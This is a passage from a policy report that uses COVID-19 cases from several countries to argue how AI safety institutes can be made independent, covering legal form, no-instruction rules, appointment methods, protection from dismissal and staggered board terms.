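Switzerland's task force of about 70 scientists disagreed with the authorities in public. In late August 2020 it warned against allowing events of more than 1,000 people again, but the authorities allowed them from October. Its members criticised such decisions in the press. Right-wing parties in the government then tried to bar the task force by law from giving its opinions directly to the public, but parliament rejected the proposal in March 2021.

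These comparisons are good evidence of whether governments followed scientific advice, but that is a poor measure of the advisers' independence. Italy's government largely followed its pandemic committee, even though the country's peacetime advice system was politicised, with most advice coming from ministers' offices. Chancellor Merkel usually agreed with her scientists, so Germany may have followed their advice partly because of her own views. The Swiss task force lost several arguments but said openly what it thought, and parliament protected its right to do so. The Swiss scientists did well if judged by whether sound findings reach people who can act on them.

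Hadorn and colleagues acknowledge that a clear causal link is hard to argue, and note that Switzerland had a much higher infection rate than the other two countries but did not fare worse in deaths. Their most useful suggestion for an institute is that experts and officials should get used to working together before an emergency. Switzerland's task force was new, and the scientists and politicians had little practice dealing with each other.

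### Misreported deaths in up to 158 countries

Larger studies use excess mortality, which is how many more people died than expected from earlier years. If a government reports 10,000 COVID-19 deaths while 30,000 more people than usual have died, it has probably missed or hidden many of the deaths the virus caused. The gap can also have innocent causes, because some countries tested few people and some patients died of other illnesses when hospitals were overloaded.

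For *Manipulation of information in times of crisis* (2026), Karlinsky and Shayo collected death records from 134 countries for 2020 and 2021. Between 45 and 55 per cent of the governments misreported their COVID-19 death toll, almost always by understating it. Together, the 134 countries reported 5.08 million deaths, against an estimated 12.47 million. Limited capacity to diagnose and record deaths did not explain most of the shortfall. Misreporting was higher where governments faced fewer social and institutional constraints, in countries that held elections during the period, and in countries with a communist past.

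Governments can misreport deaths without meaning to deceive, but publicity for the study blurred this distinction. King's College London's *Data manipulation concealed true human cost of pandemic, study finds* (2026) said that "more than half" of governments may have manipulated data. According to Gizmodo's *Roughly Half the World’s Governments Underestimated Covid Deaths by the Millions*, however, the two economists acknowledged that some countries may have counted a death only when they were certain of its cause. They ranked limits on the executive as the most important set of constraints, but did not claim that these limits caused honest reporting.

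*Does ‘Data fudging’ explain the autocratic advantage?* (Neumayer and Plümper, 2022) provides the most usable effect size. It estimates how the gap between excess and official deaths from March 2020 to December 2021 varied with a country's score on an index of liberal democracy, controlling for infection rates, age, vaccination, income, the strictness of restrictions and the effectiveness of government. In the 93 countries with reported figures for total deaths, the most autocratic undercounted by 12.7 more deaths per 100,000 people a month than the most democratic, or 6,350 more a month in a country of 50 million.

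The effect shrank by about 40 per cent when Neumayer and Plümper widened the sample to 158 countries by adding places where the World Health Organization had to estimate total deaths. Those estimates rely partly on official COVID-19 counts, so they probably understate the gap where a government cheats. The effect in the wider sample was no longer statistically significant with one alternative measure of democracy. In the smaller sample, the model accounted for only about 18 per cent of the variation. Neumayer and Plümper say they cannot prove that any particular government undercounted on purpose, except Belarus, whose figures they consider plainly fabricated.

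Other teams reached similar results with different methods. Aizenman, Cukierman and colleagues (2022), in *Gaps Between Official and Excess Covid-19 Mortality Measures*, found a smaller ratio of excess to official deaths in countries where citizens had more voice and governments were more accountable. Adam and Tsarsitalidou (2022), in *Data misreporting during the COVID19 crisis*, checked the first digits of reported case numbers against a pattern found in many naturally growing quantities, and found autocracies more likely to misreport. Adiguzel, Cansunar and Corekcioglu (2020), in *Truth or Dare?*, also ran digit tests and found suggestive signs of manipulation in China, Russia, Turkey and the US.

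Digit tests deserve less trust than excess-death comparisons. Neumayer and Plümper point out that the first-digit pattern appears reliably only when the numbers range over a factor of about 10,000, and few countries' daily death counts vary that much. This weakens the tests as evidence against any one government, but it matters less for the broad association with democracy, which the excess-death studies found without using digit tests.

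These studies agree that governments with fewer constraints publish less reliable numbers, but they are much less help in choosing between two drafts of a British or American charter. The countries they compare range from Belarus to western Europe and differ in many ways at once. Neumayer and Plümper argue that democracies report more honestly partly because independent health institutions collect the data and partly because free media expose irregularities, but they did not measure the two separately. An agency with strong legal protection and no press to report its findings might do no better than an unprotected agency in a country with good journalists.

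### The same law, different conduct

Comparing Russia's regions avoids part of this problem, because they had similar laws and a shared language and history. In 2020 the Kremlin left most of the pandemic response to regional governors. In a research summary for the Cato Institute, economists compared official and excess deaths across the regions and found that manipulation varied with the strength of local civil society and the quality of regional institutions. Because the laws differed little, something else explains much of the variation. However, Russia is an autocracy, and a statute may matter more where courts can enforce it against the government.

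The CDC's custom of keeping drafts from outsiders returned under a new president without a new statute. This also suggests that an agency's de facto independence can rise or fall with the people in charge while its statutory independence does not change.

An expert body can have more independence in practice than the law gives it, as well as less. SAGE gained no legal right to publish, but the government found it hard to claim that it was following the science while hiding who the scientists were. This pressure worked because ministers wanted SAGE's credibility. It would not work on leaders who are happy to dismiss their experts as biased.

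Sweden is the best case for the opposite view, that law itself restrains ministers, but the cause may run the other way. A country whose politicians already respect expert agencies is more likely to write that respect into its constitution and keep it there. Law and good conduct would then appear together even if the law had no effect. The ministry official's frustration suggests that the Swedish rule had some force of its own, but Sweden had no ministers determined to break it in 2020, so nobody can say how it would fare under them.

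Leaders and publics also differ between countries in ways that no agency charter controls. Bayerlein, Boese and colleagues (2021) studied weekly data from 42 countries in 2020 and found evidence that populist governments took weaker measures and that the pandemic hit their countries harder. Baum, Musolino and colleagues (2024), in *Thinking politically about intersectoral action*, compared 16 countries and stressed public trust, a free and supportive civil society, and leaders' willingness to accept science. Any of these could lead to both a well-treated agency and a well-run response. Comparing a trusting country that has a protected agency with a divided country that lacks one will therefore overstate the charter's effect, because some of the difference comes from trust.

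### Health outcomes and honest mistakes

Death rates alone do not settle whether strong, independent experts helped countries through the pandemic. Ladi, Panagiotatou and colleagues (2022), in *The role of experts and evidence-informed policies*, sorted 16 countries into high, medium and low involvement of experts and compared their deaths per million. The high group included Australia, Germany, South Korea and Sweden, and the low group included Brazil, Bulgaria, India, Russia and the US. They concluded that heavy use of experts is necessary for success but does not guarantee it, and conceded that the link to mortality was not straightforward.

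India is an exception in their table. It is in the low group but had 374 official deaths per million by August 2022, fewer than any country in the high group. However, the honesty of these official counts is in question, and Baum and colleagues' table puts India's excess deaths at about 2,660 per million by December 2022, roughly seven times as many. Excess deaths include people the pandemic killed indirectly, and the dates differ by a few months, but these differences don't explain a gap that large. A study that uses official deaths to judge how governments treat experts can therefore favor the governments that hid the most deaths.

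The sorting of countries is also uncertain. Ladi and colleagues treated public clashes between politicians and experts as a sign of low involvement, which lowers the rating of countries where experts feel free to disagree publicly. Their index puts the US and India in the low group for the vaccine rollout, but in their conclusions they name only Russia and Bulgaria as reluctant to involve experts at that stage.

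Even with better death figures, comparing countries' death rates would not show whether independent advice worked. Australia, where interviewees said the government preferred not to share data, had about 66 excess deaths per 100,000 people by December 2022, according to Baum and colleagues, while the US had 418. Vietnam, a one-party state, had 87. Islands can close their borders, older populations die in greater numbers, and governments can make good decisions for reasons unrelated to their advisers. An agency's charter should be judged by whether the agency's findings were sound and available, because deaths also depend on what everyone else did afterward.

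Political independence does not ensure that an agency's findings are correct. Early in the pandemic the CDC released a flawed test kit, and Howard and colleagues attribute much of the early gap in American case data to the agency's own mistakes. A no-instruction rule would not have prevented the flaw, because it was technical. A second laboratory might have helped if it had the right to check the kit before release and had an alternative ready. An AI safety institute could similarly build a flawed test that misses a dangerous ability, and political independence would not prevent that error.

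Independence may have worsened the Swedish agency's error. Some of its outside advisers recognised early that the virus spread more easily than influenza, but felt that the agency kept relying on assumptions based on influenza. Staff argued about the data in private but presented a single view in public, partly because they feared confusing people who were following the advice voluntarily. The official Swedish inquiry thought the government had seen too few competing views and recommended that it receive data from more than one authority in future. The United States had the opposite problem, because politicians could choose the figure they liked from many sources. A charter can reduce both risks by letting outsiders check the agency's methods and requiring leaders who cite a different figure to name its source.

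The Swedish rule also did not protect the agency's skills. From 2010 the government turned a specialised infectious disease institute into a broader public health body, and some interviewees said it lost expertise as a result. Budget constraints had also ended routine antibody surveys, which would have improved the models. A government barred from directing an agency's daily work can still reorganise the agency or let its funding run down, and it can do either without a hostile motive.

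### How much weight the conclusions can bear

Governments under strain often publish misleading figures, and do so more where fewer institutions and citizens can check them. This is the best-supported conclusion, because several teams found the association using different data and methods. It justifies planning for hostile leadership in every charter, including those of countries with good records. The country studies also provide strong evidence that leaders can neutralise experts without changing any results. They document in detail how leaders withheld findings, quoted them selectively and used other advisers. A rule that only forbids tampering with results would not cover most of the interference they describe.

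The comparisons give suggestive evidence for particular remedies. Sweden's experience supports a legal bar on instructions, Britain's supports publishing advice, and Switzerland's difficulties support building working relations before an emergency. Each remedy has a plausible mechanism and at least one case behind it, but its apparent benefit could be due to something else about the country. This evidence is a reasonable basis for adding a rule with few drawbacks to a charter, but a weak one for giving up something valuable, such as an institute's access to decision-makers, in exchange for more formal independence. None of the comparisons isolated the effect of fixed terms, protection from dismissal or guaranteed budgets, so support for those has to come from other evidence.

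We can only conjecture that a law which worked under restrained leaders would hold against determined ones. Applying lessons from viruses to AI models is also conjecture, because AI has no equivalent of the death registries that helped researchers catch governments undercounting COVID-19 deaths. Those registries record every death, whatever its cause, so the total could expose a false COVID-19 figure. Turkey became much harder to check when it stopped publishing its total.

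## Choosing the legal form and limiting ministers' instructions

A country's laws show what a minister can do to an agency without anyone else's approval, but comparing countries cannot show how much a given legal protection achieves. Whoever drafts an agency's charter chooses its legal form, which determines who can abolish, rename or merge it, and decides whether to include a no-instruction rule, which limits what ministers can tell the agency to do while it exists. An agency can have either protection without the other.

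### Four legal forms

The forms in the table run from weakest to strongest. To "redirect" an agency means to give it different work.

| Legal form | Example | Who can abolish, rename or merge it | Who can redirect it | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit inside a ministry | US AI testing centre | The minister | The minister | Days |
| Executive agency | Public Health England | The minister | The minister | A day to announce, months to complete |
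| Body created by statute | RIVM, the Dutch public health institute | Parliament | The minister, within the statute | Months |
| Body protected by the constitution | Sweden's central bank | Parliament, by amending the constitution | Nobody, in its core tasks | Not before the next general election |

An executive agency has its own management and accounts but legally remains part of its ministry, so ministers can end its agency status as easily as they grant it. The Dutch health and finance ministers gave RIVM agency status from January 2004 by signing a short order, Staatscourant's *Instellingsbesluit baten–lastendienst Rijksinstituut voor Volksgezondheid en Milieu* (2003). The table lists RIVM as a statutory body because parliament had also passed an act for it in 1996.

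A statute, such as the one Australia passed for its disease control centre in 2025, moves the decision to parliament. That makes a change slower and more public, but not necessarily difficult. The Dutch parliament amended RIVM's act through an omnibus act, Staatsblad's *Verzamelwet VWS 2020* (2020), which also corrected a misspelt verb in several social security laws. The government sent the bill to the Council of State, which reviews draft laws, on 1 July 2019. The council had no comments, according to Staatscourant's *Advies Raad van State* (2019), and the bill became law seven months later. The amendment strengthened RIVM's independence, but a government with a majority could weaken that independence by the same route, and few people would notice.

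Constitutional protection is much harder to remove. Sweden amends its constitution only if parliament passes the same text twice, with a general election in between. Hardly any country is likely to give an AI safety institute constitutional protection, so most drafters will be choosing among the other three forms.

### How England abolished its agency in mid-pandemic

The British health department set up Public Health England as an executive agency in 2013. On 18 August 2020 the department announced the agency's abolition, according to the Health Foundation's *Abolition of Public Health England*. Its replacement, the National Institute for Health Protection, started work the same day. It combined the old agency with the test-and-trace service and a biosecurity centre under one interim head, and reported directly to the health secretary, Matt Hancock. The institute was due to be formally established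 in spring 2021, according to the Health Foundation's *Government announces creation of new organisation, National Institute for Health Protection* (2020). By then the government had renamed it the UK Health Security Agency.

Jarman and colleagues thought that no other country had abolished its public health agency during the pandemic, and they took Britain's decision to do so as clear evidence that its advisers lacked autonomy. The agency had made mistakes, however. Stephen Peckham, a health policy professor quoted in the University of Kent's *Public Health England* (2020), said that newspapers and politicians had blamed it for abandoning contact tracing in March, testing too little, overstating daily deaths and leading poorly. Sarah Nickson of the Institute for Government, a research group, said that it "hasn't had a good crisis". She warned that replacing it would be disruptive and might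 not fix the problem, and that the future of its work on cancer, tobacco and obesity was uncertain.

Hancock may have wanted better coordination, someone to blame, or both. South Korea promoted its disease control centre to a full agency the following month, so reorganising in a pandemic need not weaken expertise. Hancock could act without a vote in Parliament because the agency was legally part of his department. If a statute had established the agency, he would probably still have won a vote, given his party's large majority, but he would first have had to tell Parliament where each of the agency's functions would go. An AI safety institute would be even easier to merge into another body because it is far smaller.

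### What the German minutes show about instructions

Establishing an agency's role in law does not protect its judgement. Germany's Robert Koch Institute has a legally defined advisory role, but the health ministry still supervises it. The minutes of the institute's COVID-19 crisis team are a rare record of how that supervision worked.

The online magazine *Multipolar* sued for the minutes. According to a Bundestag paper, the first release covered January 2020 to April 2021 and had more than 1,000 blacked-out passages, which a law firm justified in a 1,059-page letter. The magazine's report prompted suspicions that someone outside the institute had influenced its decision to raise the official risk rating in March 2020. *RKI-Protokolle veröffentlicht* reports that Karl Lauterbach, the health minister when the minutes came out in March 2024, denied this and said the institute had worked independently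 of political instruction.

The more damaging entries, which another Bundestag paper quotes from press reports, concern Lauterbach's own time in office. That began in December 2021, so his denial about 2020 does not answer them. The institute's scientists had thought several times that the risk rating should be lowered. According to one entry, the ministry refused a reduction from "very high" to "high". Another entry, also quoted in a related Bundestag paper, recommends lowering the rating only to "high" at first, rather than to "moderate", "for strategic reasons" related to the ministry. According to the press reports, Lauterbach had personally given the instruction, for political reasons.

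These short quotations are second-hand, mostly from the tabloid *Bild*. They are good evidence that the ministry could in practice block a rating and that staff shaped a proposal to suit the ministry. The evidence for Lauterbach's personal order and his motives is weaker because it rests on the newspaper's account. In 2022, before any of these minutes were public, Jarman and colleagues praised the autonomy of German institutions.

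The ministry's refusal may have been defensible. A risk rating is partly a scientific judgement and partly a signal to the public, and elected leaders may reasonably decide what signal to send. The minutes also record a concern that an earlier downgrade could look like de-escalation. But the public mistook the rating for the scientists' own view. A charter can avoid this by requiring the institute to publish its measurements and its assessment of them, and the minister to set any official alert level in the minister's own name.

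The German case also shows that political pressure can push a risk rating up. The ministry wanted the danger rated higher than the scientists did. A government that wanted emergency powers over an AI company could similarly press an institute to call a model more dangerous than the institute's tests had shown.

### The Dutch rule on methods and reporting

RIVM has the protection that the Robert Koch Institute lacks. Under Article 5 of its founding act, Staatsblad's *Wet op het RIVM* (1996), the health minister may not instruct the director-general on the methods the institute uses to carry out its research and report the results. The same act places the institute under that minister, who also appoints the director-general. In the 1996 debate, recorded by the Tweede Kamer, a member of parliament said that on the institute's tasks, the bill did more to formalise an existing arrangement than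 to change course. The Dutch rule, like the Swedish constitution, may therefore partly reflect good conduct that already existed.

The original rule had a large gap because it covered only research listed in the institute's multi-year programmes, and the two main programmes, on health and the environment, needed the minister's approval. For a third programme, on research that the director-general thought the institute needed to do its job, he only had to consult ministers. The 2020 amendment extended the rule to all research under the article that sets out the institute's tasks, including monitoring and surveillance. Parliament also told the supervisory committee to guard the independence of the institute's research as well as its scientific quality. Ministers appoint up to seven members to the committee, but the Dutch academy of sciences nominates the chair and one other.

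Ministers keep a strong say in what the institute studies. It works on commission and, according to RIVM, decides with its clients what needs research. Once it has a commission, it alone decides how to do the work.

The rule still has gaps. It binds only the health minister, although several ministries commission work from the institute, and it did not cover publication. In mid-2020 someone lodged a legal objection to an interim report that the institute planned to publish, and officials discovered that the director-general had no formal power to make some decisions to publish, though the institute had always made them. The health minister delegated the power that autumn in Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister van Volksgezondheid, Welzijn en Sport* (2020). Because a minister can withdraw that power by another order, the statute itself should grant it.

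The rule did not keep drafts away from the ministry either, and officials who read a draft can make their wishes clear without giving an instruction. During the pandemic, the ministry received draft advice from the Outbreak Management Team, the expert group that RIVM convened. This had stopped by June 2023, when the minister told parliament that he now passed on the final advice as soon as it arrived.

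The evidence suggests that the rule worked, but most of it comes from people close to the institute. In a quick review of March to September 2020, released by the Ministerie van VWS, the supervisory committee examined five topics, including epidemic modelling and the validation of rapid tests, and concluded that the institute had kept its independence. The institute's head, Hans Brug, agreed in a 2022 webinar, summarised in IANPHI's *How National Public Health Institutes Exercised Scientific Independence during the COVID-19 Pandemic*. He thought it crucial to be "at the table" with decision-makers, but admitted that this made outsiders doubt the institute's independence.

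The committee exercises its own judgement, although it depends on ministers for its appointments and on RIVM for its secretary. In its *Jaarverslag 2024* (Commissie van Toezicht RIVM, 2025), it again judged the institute independent but warned of a growing trend towards "science to order", in which governments use experts to support policies they have already proposed. It saw no acute threat but suggested that the institute work through scenarios of possible threats. No Dutch minister seems to have openly tried to break the rule, so nobody knows how well it would withstand such an attempt.

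### What the Swedish constitution protects, and what it cost

Sweden's main constitutional law, *The Instrument of Government* (2024), places agencies under the government but forbids any public authority, including parliament, to determine how an agency decides a particular case that involves applying the law or using public power over an individual or a local authority. This is narrower than the common account that the constitution stops ministers from directing an agency's daily work. An order to quarantine one person would be such a case, but a forecast of infections or general advice on masks probably would not.

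The central bank has much broader protection. No public authority may determine how it decides in its areas of responsibility, and the bank may not request or receive instructions from anyone. The drafters of the constitution could have used similar wording to protect all the work of every agency if they had wanted to.

Much of the Public Health Agency's freedom in 2020 must therefore have come from elsewhere. According to Wenander's *Administrative Constitutional Review in Sweden*, Sweden, unlike most European countries, organises its agencies as bodies separate from the ministries. Ministers were also used to deferring to them. Sweden is thus weaker evidence for a legal bar on instructions than it first appears, though it still supports organisational separation. The constitution does not guarantee the agency's existence either, and the government had reorganised its predecessor without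 hindrance.

The separation had drawbacks. The official Corona Commission's final report to the Government of Sweden (2022) found that ministers had depended too one-sidedly on the agency's assessments, for which a single person, the director-general, was ultimately responsible. It called this unsatisfactory in a serious crisis. The commission thought the government should have led from the start and taken more rigorous measures in February and March 2020. Sweden at times had one of Europe's highest death rates that spring, although it ended 2021 with one of the lowest levels of excess mortality. The commission also considered the reliance on voluntary measures fundamentally correct, so it did not reject the experts' approach entirely.

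The record suggests that the fault lay partly in how ministers used the agency. In July 2020 they accepted three scenarios covering a whole year, and they did not request regular analyses until late November. On 8 October they received information pointing to a worse course than the agency's worst-case scenario, and the commission thought they should have introduced further measures immediately. The commission also said they should have consulted other experts on infectious disease. The health minister, Lena Hallengren, rejected that last criticism when speaking to The Local.

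The constitution did not stop ministers from asking for a second opinion, and a power to instruct the agency would not have given them a better forecast. The sensible response to the commission is therefore to keep the agency independent and add rival sources of advice. A government could set up a second team before any emergency and give it the same data as the agency. It could also require the agency's head to record serious disagreements among senior staff, so that ministers would depend less on one person's view.

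Rival advice also has limits. The October warning shows that ministers may hesitate even when they have a contrary assessment, and hostile leaders can quote whichever team suits them. Publishing both teams' methods and results makes selective quotation harder. A second AI team also needs access to the same unreleased model, which agreements with developers should provide for from the start.

### Should unelected experts answer to elected leaders?

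The democratic objection to independence is serious. Voters can remove a minister but not the director of an institute, and an expert who is wrong may face no consequences. The Dutch health minister, Ernst Kuipers, made a version of this argument in June 2023, after parliament had asked about turning RIVM into an independent administrative body outside the ministry's hierarchy. In his reply, *Vaststelling van de begrotingsstaten van het Ministerie van Volksgezondheid, Welzijn en Sport* (Ministerie van VWS, 2023), he wrote that parliament can hold a minister to account only for powers the minister has, so moving the institute further from the ministry would reduce democratic control.

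Kuipers also thought the move would be expensive and change little, since ministries would still commission the research. Dutch law reserves the independent form for bodies that can impose rights and duties on others, which RIVM cannot do. Most AI safety institutes could not meet that condition either.

However, Kuipers defended the no-instruction rule in the same letter. He objected to distance from the ministry, and a ban on instructions about methods and findings does not create that distance. The ban also helps voters hold ministers to account. If a minister can change a finding, outsiders cannot tell whether a bad decision came from bad information or from ignoring good information. Jarman and colleagues argue that elected politicians are the right people to balance interests, and that independent and transparent advice lets the public see how they do it.

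The rule should also restrain experts. Herwig Ostermann, who runs Austria's public health institute, told the 2022 webinar that policymakers had once asked scientists to tell them what to do and promised to do it. He thought the responsible ministers should explain political trade-offs themselves. An AI safety institute that announces a model must not go on sale is also taking over the ministers' job, because that decision depends in part on the model's benefits and on what rival countries are doing.

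Findings and policy are not completely separate. For example, testers must decide how many attempts to give a model before concluding that it cannot do a task, and more attempts tend to produce more alarming results. That choice reflects a view about how cautious to be, and experts have no special authority on that question. A minister who disagrees should be able to request a second analysis with different assumptions, as long as the first stays on the record.

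Experts also need someone other than the minister to check them, because outside review can correct an institute without giving a minister control of its findings. RIVM has outside scientists audit its work, and a national body reviews how it handles complaints about research integrity. In one recent case, that body found that RIVM had not handled a complaint carefully enough or properly separated the roles of the people involved. RIVM changed its procedure and reopened the case in 2025.

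### A model clause

An AI safety institute could stay close to its ministry, as RIVM does, if a statute creates it and includes a clause like this:

1. The minister may set the institute's priorities, including which models and risks it examines and by what date. The minister must do so in writing, and the institute must enter each direction in a register open to parliament.
2. No minister, official or political adviser may instruct the institute on its methods, its findings or how it reports them. The institute may not seek or follow such an instruction.
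3. The institute may examine and report on any serious risk from advanced AI on its own initiative.
4. The minister decides what the government does about a finding, including any official alert level, and announces the decision in the minister's own name.
5. If another public body takes over any of the institute's work, this clause applies to that body for that work.

The second paragraph covers the same subject as the Dutch rule and is as broad as the rule for the Swedish central bank. It applies to a head of government's aides as well as the responsible minister, and it gives staff a legal reason to refuse a quiet request. The written register would record what the White House, for example, had asked of the US AI testing centre. The register goes to parliament rather than straight to the public because some directions would reveal which threats a government is worried about.

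Some directions will be borderline. Suppose a minister tells the institute to test only the version of a model that the public can buy, and never the version without safeguards. This direction resembles a priority but also does much to determine the result. Under the third paragraph, the institute could still test the other version if the developer agreed. If the developer refused, the institute could state in its report what the minister had excluded.

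A clause that bars ministers from instructing a director needs to be backed by protection against dismissal, because a minister may still be able to dismiss the director.

### Two ways round the clause

A hostile leadership could obey a no-instruction rule and still get around it by giving the sensitive work to another body. The June 2026 order on AI testing did not change the US centre's mission, but it put the classified hacking tests under the NSA and two other bodies. Officials may have had good security reasons, but the effect on the centre would have been the same without them. The fifth paragraph of the clause is meant to extend the protection to whichever body does the work.

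A government could start a new testing programme outside the institute and deny that any work had moved. The statute should therefore define the institute's work by function, such as testing advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities on the government's behalf, and require ministers to tell parliament when another body starts doing that work. An intelligence agency will probably resist rules written for a civilian institute, and some of its objections will be fair. At a minimum, the institute should keep copies of its past results when work leaves it.

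Ministers could also narrow the mandate until the rule protects very little. The original Dutch act allowed this, because the minister could refuse to approve a study for the health or environment programme, and research outside the programmes had no protection. An AI statute would have the same weakness if it let ministers define "advanced AI model" by regulation, since they could exclude a model they did not want examined. The statute should define the term itself and let the institute add models it considers comparably dangerous.

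Ministers can shrink an agency's mandate in practice without changing its wording, by setting so many priorities that the staff have no time for anything else. Since the 1996 act, RIVM's director-general has been allowed to draw up a programme of the institute's own research without the minister's approval. But the Commissie van Toezicht RIVM reported that the institute still had too little money for research of its own choosing because it relied on commissioned work.

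## Appointing leaders and protecting them from dismissal

How much a director risks by refusing a minister's instruction depends on who chose the director, what grounds the law requires for dismissal and who takes over afterwards.

### Four ways to fill the post

Ministers can appoint an agency's head quickly, and voters know whom to blame for a bad appointment. Ministers may also listen more readily to someone they picked. But a hostile government can use the same power to install a loyalist within days, and appointment by ministers did not keep directors in post at the US AI testing centre in 2026.

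Under an expert shortlist, a panel assesses the candidates and the minister picks from those it approves. Britain's code for public appointments has a comply-or-explain rule, under which a minister can choose somebody the panel rejected but must first consult an independent commissioner and must justify the choice in public. Many of the people best able to judge candidates for an AI safety agency have worked for AI developers or may want to. A panel of AI specialists alone could reduce political capture while increasing industry capture, so it should also include people who have tested aircraft or medicines.

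Legislative confirmation adds a public hearing, where legislators can ask a candidate about conflicts of interest. It is a weak check when the government's party controls the chamber. In February 2026 the US Senate voted 50–45, on party lines, to put the airline executive John DeLeeuw on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents. He replaced Alvin Brown, a Democrat whom President Trump had dismissed, and Brown's lawsuit was still pending, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Confirms Trump's Nominee to Replace Fired NTSB Democrat* (2026).

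Split nomination lets several bodies fill seats on a board. The president names four members of the US Commission on Civil Rights, and congressional leaders name the other four. No single leader can pack such a board, but the board can deadlock, and its members may act as delegates of whoever appointed them. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court held that under the US Constitution, people whom Congress appoints may investigate and report but may not enforce the law. Congress could therefore probably appoint some members of an AI safety institute that only tests and reports.

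These methods can be combined. For the head of GAO, Congress's auditor, a commission of congressional leaders recommends candidates, the president nominates one and the Senate confirms. The head serves a 15-year term, and only Congress can remove them. An AI safety institute could have a small board that hires the director, with the minister, parliament and a national science academy each filling some of the seats. Hostile political leaders would then have to win over the board before they could replace the director.

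### Brazil's health ministers and its drug regulator

Brazil's response to COVID-19 allows a comparison between officials with and without protection from dismissal under the same president. Jair Bolsonaro opposed lockdowns, promoted the malaria drug chloroquine and disparaged vaccines. He could dismiss health ministers at will, and on 16 April 2020 he dismissed Luiz Henrique Mandetta, a doctor who had defended social distancing. The next minister, the oncologist Nelson Teich, resigned on 15 May after disagreeing with Bolsonaro over chloroquine.

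Eduardo Pazuello, an army general with no medical training, took over the ministry. Within days it extended its chloroquine guidance to mild cases. In June it stopped publishing cumulative deaths, and a Supreme Court judge ordered it to resume. In October Pazuello announced a plan to buy 46 million doses of CoronaVac, a Chinese vaccine that a São Paulo state institute was helping to produce. Bolsonaro overruled him the next day. Pazuello then said in a video with the president that Bolsonaro gave the orders and he obeyed.

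Anvisa, the federal drug regulator, had the authority to decide whether Brazilians could use the vaccines. Its five directors serve five-year terms that end in different years. The president nominates them and the Senate approves the nominations, but the president cannot remove directors at will. Directors lose their posts early only if they resign, receive a final court conviction or an adverse disciplinary finding, or break the rules on outside interests.

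Anvisa's head, Antonio Barra Torres, seemed unlikely to oppose Bolsonaro. He was a navy doctor and an ally of the president, who had nominated him and most of the other directors. He had also joined Bolsonaro at a rally in March 2020. That November, Anvisa suspended the CoronaVac trial after a volunteer died. The institute running the trial said the death had nothing to do with the vaccine. Bolsonaro celebrated the suspension as a victory. Anvisa let the trial resume two days later, but critics suspected that politics had influenced the suspension.

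On 17 January 2021, in a televised meeting, Anvisa's directors voted unanimously to authorise CoronaVac and the Oxford–AstraZeneca vaccine for emergency use. In December 2021 the agency approved Pfizer's vaccine for children aged 5 to 11. Bolsonaro said he wanted to publish the names of the officials responsible. Anvisa's staff had already received death threats, and the agency asked for police protection. When Bolsonaro asked in January 2022 what interest lay behind the approval, Anvisa's head, Barra Torres, replied in an open letter that the president should order an investigation if he had evidence of corruption and retract his remarks if he did not. Barra Torres served until his term ended in December 2024, almost two years after Bolsonaro left office.

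This is good evidence that protection from dismissal matters, because the same president had chosen the leaders of both bodies and was hostile to the advice of both. The staggered terms did much less, since enough seats had opened by late 2020 for Bolsonaro to fill most of the board, but he had no way to remove the people he had appointed.

The comparison makes Anvisa look slightly better than it should, because a health minister is a politician whom a president should be able to dismiss. Anvisa also had powerful allies, including the governor of São Paulo, who had staked his reputation on CoronaVac. An AI safety institute may have nobody waiting for its findings. Protecting Anvisa's directors from dismissal also did not give them control over how their decisions were carried out. After Anvisa approved vaccination for children, the health ministry held a public consultation on it, and the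 first child received a dose about four weeks after the approval.

### The US vaccine committee and the CDC director

American vaccine advisers had far less protection. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) recommends to the CDC who should receive which vaccines. Its members served staggered terms of up to four years, but the health secretary appointed them and could remove them without showing cause. On 9 June 2025 the secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17. He cited conflicts of interest and the need to restore public trust. He also complained that, without the dismissals, the Trump administration could not have appointed a majority until 2028. If Kennedy had been obliged to respect the staggered terms, they would have delayed that majority by about three years.

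His complaint about timing deserves an answer, because an outgoing government that fills many seats in its last year constrains its successor. A charter can prevent this by fixing the date each seat becomes vacant and forbidding early reappointments.

Two days after the dismissals, Kennedy named eight replacements, some of them prominent critics of COVID-19 vaccines. One withdrew before the first meeting, and Kennedy added more members in September.

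Congress had given the CDC's director a different safeguard, requiring Senate confirmation from 2025. The Senate confirmed Susan Monarez, a microbiologist, late that July, and the White House dismissed her on 27 August, less than a month after she took office. She told a Senate committee that Kennedy had demanded that she approve ACIP's recommendations in advance and dismiss career scientists. Kennedy denied demanding advance approval, and said that when he asked her whether she was trustworthy, she answered no. The hearing put both accounts on record, but senators could not reinstate her, and the law allowed the president to dismiss her without cause.

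The Senate had confirmed the director who refused, but it did not vote on whether either of her acting successors was fit for the post. The first was Kennedy's deputy, Jim O'Neill. Jay Bhattacharya, who was already running the NIH, replaced him in February 2026.

The courts protected the committee more than they protected the director. In March 2026 a federal judge in Boston, ruling on a suit by medical associations, suspended most of Kennedy's appointments to ACIP and the votes its new members had taken. The judge found that the government had probably broken the law on federal advisory committees, which requires a balanced membership. So courts can enforce a rule on who may sit on a committee even when no rule protects its current members from dismissal. But the ruling came nine months after the dismissals, and by then several states had formed alliances to issue their own vaccine advice.

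### How long staggered terms hold

Staggered terms delay a takeover until a new government holds a majority of seats, which is (*n* + 1)/2 on a board with an odd number of seats, *n*. The table assumes that one seat falls vacant each year, that the government starts with no allies on the board, and that it fills every vacancy immediately. The last column adds the resignations of two members with years left in their terms.

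| Seats | Vacancies needed for a new majority | When the majority changes | With two resignations at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | Third year | First year |
| 7 | 4 | Fourth year | Second year |
| 9 | 5 | Fifth year | Third year |

Only the board of nine outlasts a four-year government. A British parliament can last five years, so a British board would need 11 seats. That is a lot of people to oversee an institute with about a hundred staff, and there may not be that many qualified people without ties to a developer.

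Longer gaps between vacancies achieve the same delay with fewer seats. The Federal Reserve Board, which oversees the US central bank, has seven members on staggered 14-year terms, according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook* (2026). One seat becomes vacant every two years, so the fourth vacancy comes in a new government's seventh or eighth year. But someone who understood AI models well in 2026 may not understand them in 2040. Seven seats with a vacancy every 18 months would be a reasonable compromise for an AI safety institute. Terms would last ten and a half years, and the fourth vacancy would come at least four and a half years after a new government took office.

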